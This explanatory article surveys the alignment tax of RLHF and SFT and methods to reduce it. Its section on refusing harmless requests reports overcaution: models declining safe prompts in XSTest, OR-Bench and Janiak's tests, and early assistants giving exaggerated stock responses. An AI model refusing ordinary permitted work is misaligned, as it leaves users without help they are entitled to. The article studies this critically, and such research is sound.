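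The training objectives suggest why RLHF could harm calibration. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the first option is right 70% of the time. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and SFT is lowest when the model gives that option a probability of 0.7, whereas expected reward is highest when the model always chooses it. A KL penalty limits this shift, but with a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 still raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.95, even though the option is still right only 70% of the time.

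SFT can also harm calibration, because a model trained for many passes over a small dataset can assign too much probability to the answers it has memorised. This may have happened to InstructGPT's SFT model, whose loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass.

Newer measurements suggest the problem persists. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some questions, the favourite led by over 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. The paper traces this to post-training for instruction-following.

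Lack of variety also weakens a common check on confidence, asking a question several times to see whether the answers agree. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Liu's finding that, after alignment, the answers to between 40% and 79% of questions in the misconception test TruthfulQA all had the same meaning. In the OLMo 3 experiment, taking the most common of 16 answers made every model less accurate on that test, because the models kept repeating the misconception.

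Several remedies have worked at least partly. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, largely corrected one RLHF model's calibration. Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that RLHF models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models favour answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality, and proposed correcting the reward during PPO.

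Users may not count poor calibration as a loss when they rate an answer, because they rarely see the model's probabilities and the harm comes later, when someone relies on a confident mistake.

### Refusing harmless requests

Bai and colleagues trained their assistant on separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two goals conflicted. A model can score well on harmful requests by declining them, which is easier to learn than giving useful help. Some of their early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

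XSTest, a 2023 test, measures how often models refuse harmless requests, using 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its standard system prompt and 14% without it, so training was not the only cause. OR-Bench, a later test with 80,000 such prompts, found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

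Janiak and colleagues measured how often their preference-trained models needlessly refused ordinary AlpacaEval instructions (first column) and how often they answered harmful requests from another test (second column). Both measurements used sampling at temperature 1.

| Method | Needless refusals | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.4% | 58.1% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% |
| DPO | 2.2% | 11.0% |
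| KTO | 0.9% | 28.6% |
| ORPO | 1.7% | 41.6% |

At a temperature of 0.1, PPO's needless refusals fell to 0.9%, so the effect was small and depended on the sampling temperature. The researchers set the KL penalty to keep the PPO policy within 6 nats of the SFT model. Beyond that point needless refusals rose steeply, so the effect could easily have been larger. The test also used ordinary instructions, which are easier than questions chosen to look dangerous.

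The comparison with SFT isn't quite fair, because the preference methods used safety data that the SFT model's training didn't include. SFT alone also produces needless refusals when it includes enough safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few hundred such examples made LLaMA models much safer, but too many led them to refuse safe questions that looked unsafe.

Users notice refusals immediately, unlike a loss of variety or calibration. OpenAI tried to reduce refusals with "safe completions", a training method it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method scores each answer by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, rather than training the model to decide whether to answer or refuse. For example, if someone asks how much current sets off a firework, a bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. Exact instructions might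 score 0.9 and 0, for a reward of 0. General safety advice that refers the user to the manufacturer's manual might score 0.6 and 1, for the highest reward of 0.6. In OpenAI's own tests, models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to either answer or refuse, and their remaining safety failures were less severe.

### Side effects on expressed values

Training a model to express one value can also change how it judges other values. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) asked models to judge actions in everyday scenarios and scored ten broad values, such as security, tradition and power, on a scale from −1 to 1. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to place less weight on power, using SFT in one run and DPO in another, and tested six checkpoints from each run.

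The gain is the change in the target value. The side-effect score combines the correlations, across scenarios, between the changes in each pair of values.

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at the best checkpoint | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| Gain at the last checkpoint | −0.008 | 0.109 |
| Side-effect score, average of six checkpoints | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Side-effect score, range | 0.099–0.128 | 0.122–0.158 |

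Chen and Shen's published figures show that SFT barely changed the target value, although they write that it achieves higher gains with modest side effects. DPO changed the value clearly, with only a slightly higher side-effect score. Putting a few examples in the prompt produced gains of 0.07 to 0.09 with side-effect scores of 0.10 to 0.11, which compares well with either kind of training.

The side effects may be very small. The published formula includes each value's correlation with itself, which would make every score at least 1, so the reported scores presumably exclude these self-correlations. If so, a score of 0.13 means that changes in two different values typically have a correlation of only about 0.04.

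The score also counts any linked change as a tax, even if nobody would object to it. A model that gives less weight to power and more to kindness might suit most users very well. Chen and Shen present the score as a way to describe changes, not to judge them, and they didn't ask users whether the retrained models had become worse.

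## How can the alignment tax be reduced?

OpenAI recovered most of the ability that InstructGPT had lost during PPO by mixing pretraining text into the training. This slowed training and required the original data, so researchers have since looked for less demanding methods. The simplest is to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF, which needs no pretraining data and almost no extra computation. No method has yet eliminated the losses on every test.

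### Mixing in old training data

Ouyang and colleagues called their method PPO-ptx. It tries to raise

$$J(\pi)+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The first term, J(π), is the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty. In the second term, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(z) is the policy's log probability for that text. Increasing this term amounts to continuing pretraining. The coefficient γ sets the weight of the second term, and setting it to zero gives plain PPO. OpenAI used γ = 27.8, which is hard to interpret by itself because rewards and log probabilities have different units.

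During reinforcement learning, the team also trained the policy on eight pretraining examples for every answer it generated, or about 2 million examples in total. With four examples per answer, the policy often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. Using 32 improved human ratings in preliminary experiments but made training take several times longer.

The table gives few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

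| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of that lost on DROP and translation. It also scored higher than the SFT model on three of the five tests, so little alignment tax remains when SFT is the baseline.

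PPO-ptx recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt contained no solved examples. On zero-shot DROP, where SFT had caused most of the loss, it scored 15.2, about the same as the SFT model and far below GPT-3's 27.5.

Mixing in pretraining data also lowered scores on TruthfulQA. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% with plain PPO to 68.9% with PPO-ptx, and from 52.4% to 28.5% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This may be because web text repeats many of the misconceptions that the test asks about. Labellers' overall preferences changed little.

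Ouyang and colleagues also tried to restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's lost abilities with a stronger KL penalty and no pretraining text. They used GPT-3 as the reference, so the penalty pulled the policy towards a model that still had those abilities. Even at β = 2, 100 times the default, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Setting γ to 20 or more restored both scores with a much smaller loss of reward.

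The difference probably arises because the two terms act on different text. The KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, few of which involve a reading passage, while the pretraining term covers a far wider range of text.

The benefit of PPO-ptx can also fade with longer training. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its scores on both reading tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

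### Averaging the weights

Few developers outside the large laboratories have a model's original pretraining data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared methods that mostly don't need it. Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public, so they could also test replaying that data. They measured the tax relative to the SFT model.

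The RLHF experiment used repeated best-of-n sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model answered 2,048 prompts 32 times each, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on the selected answers. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

Weight averaging takes the SFT model's parameters and moves each one part of the way towards its value after RLHF:

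$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

Lin and colleagues compared averaging the finished SFT and RLHF models with stopping after two to eight rounds, penalising changes in the weights, and training only small added matrices (LoRA). They also tried distillation, which penalises differences between the new model's outputs and the SFT model's, and a moving average of the weights during training. Every method reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging the two finished models preserved more ability than nearly all the alternatives. It also offered a better trade-off than KL penalties between 0.05 and 0.2 in PPO.

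Replaying pretraining text preserved more reading comprehension than averaging did, but less common sense and translation ability. Replay worked less well here than in InstructGPT. This may be partly because the replayed text was at most four times the RLHF data, or about 0.1% of the pretraining set. OpenAI had also found a ratio of four too low, although it measured the ratio in examples, while Lin and colleagues used tokens.

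### Why averaging might work

A model with two parameters, u and v, shows why a partial move can be good value. SFT leaves both parameters at 0 and RLHF moves both to 1. Suppose the gain in reward and the loss of old ability are

$$\text{gain} = 8(2u-u^2) + 2(2v-v^2), \qquad \text{loss} = 2u^2 + 8v^2$$

The reward is highest at the RLHF model and the old ability is highest at the SFT model, and each curve is almost flat near its maximum.

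| Model | u, v | Gain in reward | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 1, 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Average, α = 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Average, α = 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Separate α for each parameter | 0.8, 0.2 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Going halfway keeps 75% of the gain with 25% of the loss. The result in the last row is even better because u matters more for the reward and v matters more for the old ability.

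This arithmetic favours any partial move, including early stopping, so it can't explain why averaging did better than early stopping. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and that the averaged model can use both sets. They prove a version of this for simple classifiers whose features sometimes fail. If two models for the same task use 20 features each and share 10, their average is as accurate as a single model with about 27. Averaging gains nothing if the models share all 20 features, or if they are for different tasks with no categories in common.

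If the argument holds for language models, averaging should help most in the early layers, which represent basic features of words that are useful for both chat and translation. Lin and colleagues tested this by dividing the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaging one group at a time. Averaging the first eight layers raised both the reward and the scores on older abilities, and they saw the same effect in models trained with DPO and PPO. The proof is for much simpler models, but it is hard to explain gains in both measures as a mere compromise between two sets of weights.

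They then chose a separate α for each group while keeping the mean fixed, as in the last row of the example. They looked for the values that made the RLHF model's high-scoring answers most probable, and this improved on ordinary averaging. Using six or nine groups raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, so three groups worked best.

They also applied this method to two released 7-billion-parameter chat models, one based on Mistral and the other on Google's Gemma. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are based on GPT-4's judgments.

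| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β (Mistral) | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

The gains are small but consistent. Without the SFT models' scores beside them, they don't show how much of the tax averaging recovered.

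For Zephyr-7B-β the mean α was 0.2, the value Lin and colleagues recommend. By their formula, this moves the model only a fifth of the way from SFT to the finished version, so it is surprising that GPT-4 rated the answers higher. Perhaps Zephyr's DPO training had gone past its best point, and moving back towards SFT improved the answers as well as the older abilities.

### Training on both objectives together

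A developer who still has the SFT examples can use them during RLHF. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this for ChatGLM, a chat service from Zhipu AI. After SFT the model gave its name as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also sometimes made errors in JSON, a data format read by other programs. A reward model trained on people's overall preferences may give such details little weight.

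The team added an SFT loss on a small set of human-written answers for particular tasks. This resembles PPO-ptx, but the examples target known failures instead of covering the whole pretraining distribution. The team used the loss to preserve abilities, but it can also guard against errors in the reward.

The evidence that the added loss reduced the alignment tax is weak. Human judges preferred the 32-billion-parameter PPO model's answers in 30% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 15%, with the rest tied. But Hou and colleagues' ablation study covers answer length and a change to the reward, not the added loss. On a ten-point test judged by GPT-4, the PPO model scored 7.27 for professional knowledge and the SFT model scored 7.47, so some of the tax may have remained.

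Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that training in separate stages causes forgetting. While a model trains on the second objective, the loss doesn't penalise it for losing what it learned from the first. Suppose a model has one parameter w, with a loss of (w − 1)² in the first stage and (w + 1)² in the second. Training on one and then the other ends at w = −1, where the two losses average 2, and extending the second stage doesn't lower that average. Training on both together ends at w = 0, where they average 1.

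Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets this gap never disappears, however long both training stages last. They also argue that DPO's implicit KL penalty can't prevent the forgetting, because the preference data and the SFT data contain different kinds of text. InstructGPT's failed attempt to fix the problem with a KL penalty is consistent with this argument.

One remedy is to add the DPO and SFT losses at every step, but on a 1-billion-parameter model this took over 50% more time than sequential training. ALRIGHT, a method from Fernando and colleagues, instead takes a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise. They prove that it approaches the best compromise between the two objectives for the chosen λ. A variant, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever objective is further from its own optimum after weighting by λ.

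They compared these methods on Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's preference data for DPO and answers written by GPT-4 for SFT. Each cell gives results for three weightings of the two objectives, from mostly SFT to mostly DPO.

| Method | MMLU, general knowledge | Win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2, 72.8, 72.7 | 57.2%, 65.6%, 59.4% |
| Both losses at every step | 73.5, 73.4, 72.3 | 81.9%, 84.2%, 88.4% |
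| ALRIGHT | 74.7, 72.7, 75.5 | 88.3%, 85.8%, 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4, 73.4, 74.2 | 86.6%, 86.1%, 83.8% |

Joint training raised the win rate by at least 18 points at every balance between DPO and SFT, with small and mixed effects on general knowledge. Fernando and colleagues analyse a sequential method that applies DPO first and SFT second, the reverse of InstructGPT's order, so the forgetting they describe is mainly a loss of preference training. Their results are good evidence that the last stage tends to undo earlier ones, but weaker evidence that joint training would have protected InstructGPT's translation and reading abilities, which came from pretraining and not from SFT.

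### Removing harmful parts of each update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to separate the part of a safety update that damages other abilities. A gradient lists how fast a loss changes with each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Before a safety update, their method calculates gradients on small samples of general data, covering abilities such as reasoning or truthfulness. It then removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along any of these directions:

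$$\tilde g = g - U\,(U^{\top} g)$$

Here g is the safety gradient, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the general-data gradients.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (2, 1) and a general-data gradient of (−0.6, −0.8). The dot product of the gradients is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2, so a small step of size η against the safety gradient would lower the safety loss by about 5η but raise the general loss by about 2η. Removing the component of the safety gradient that lies along the general gradient leaves (0.8, −0.6). A step against this new gradient leaves the general loss about the same, but lowers the safety loss by only about η. In a model with billions of parameters and a few protected directions, the projection should usually reduce safety progress much less.

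In models trained with SFT and then DPO on safety data, this projection raised the average performance gain from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine four safety tests with six tests of other abilities, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from preserved ability and how much from added safety.

The method protects only abilities that resemble the general samples, and the guarantee holds only for very small steps. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculate the protected directions at regular intervals, which takes extra computation. They also say conflicting gradients are only one cause of the tax. A model that has learned to refuse too readily, for example, may need better safety examples.

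### Choosing less damaging preference data

Some preference pairs may cause more forgetting than others. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) score each pair for risk before DPO begins, then train only on the low-scoring pairs. Their method, BALIGN, combines three features.

The reference margin is the difference between the average log probability per token that the starting model gives to the preferred answer and to the rejected one. If the starting model already strongly favours the preferred answer, it learns little from the pair. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing that preference may require large changes to the model. Pairs with a margin near zero should therefore be safest.

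A difference in length between the two answers can also inflate DPO's margin, because the margin compares the total change in log probability over each answer's tokens. If training has raised the log probability of every token by 0.02, a preferred answer of 300 tokens gains 6 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens gains 2. The difference of 4 looks like a learned preference, although training changed the tokens in both answers equally.

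The last feature is how much vocabulary a pair shares with general training data. Kim and colleagues reason that a pair with distinctive vocabulary will change parameters that other abilities use less.

Each feature was tested separately by sorting the preference pairs into groups by risk and training on one group at a time. Forgetting is the average drop in score on general tests, and the alignment gain is the increase in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

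| Feature | Forgetting, lowest-risk group | Forgetting, fourth-lowest | Alignment gain, lowest-risk group | Alignment gain, fourth-lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 0.84 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Shared vocabulary | 0.95 | 0.84 | 3.80 | 2.61 |

Choosing pairs by reference margin or length reduced forgetting with no loss of alignment gain. Shared vocabulary affected alignment gain more than forgetting, contrary to what we would expect from the argument about separate parameters. The intermediate groups followed the trends less consistently. For instance, when pairs were grouped by length, the third group caused more forgetting than the fourth.

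The length result fits Yuan's experiment, in which training mostly on long preferred answers did the most harm to a task that needed short ones. But Kim and colleagues' measure of alignment is weak, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a similar accuracy measure was almost unrelated to DPO models' win rates. People might therefore still notice a difference between answers from models with equal alignment gains.

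### Cost, old data and alignment

| Method | Extra cost | Old data needed | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | About twice the training time | Pretraining text | Little change in human preference, but less truthful answers |
| Weight averaging | Almost none, apart from tests to choose α | None | Usually lowers reward, but raised two models' win rates |
| SFT loss during RLHF | Some extra training | Selected SFT examples | Not measured separately |
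| Alternating SFT and DPO | Little | SFT examples | Higher win rates than sequential training |
| Gradient projection | Regular gradient calculations on general data | Small general samples | Higher average over safety and other tests |
| Preference-data selection | Scoring the pairs, offset by training on fewer | A sample of general data | No loss with the best features, on a weak measure |

The rows aren't ranked, because the experiments used different models, tests and baselines. PPO-ptx has the strongest evidence from human judges, but it replaces much of the performance tax with what Leike called a development tax. Weight averaging is the easiest method to try on a finished model, since a developer can test several values of α in an afternoon. It requires the SFT model's weights, which companies may not publish alongside the finished chat model.

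A developer could combine several of these methods by selecting safer preference pairs, alternating DPO with SFT, and then averaging the final weights with those of the starting model. The benefits may overlap, though, because averaging has less to restore in a model that forgot less during training.
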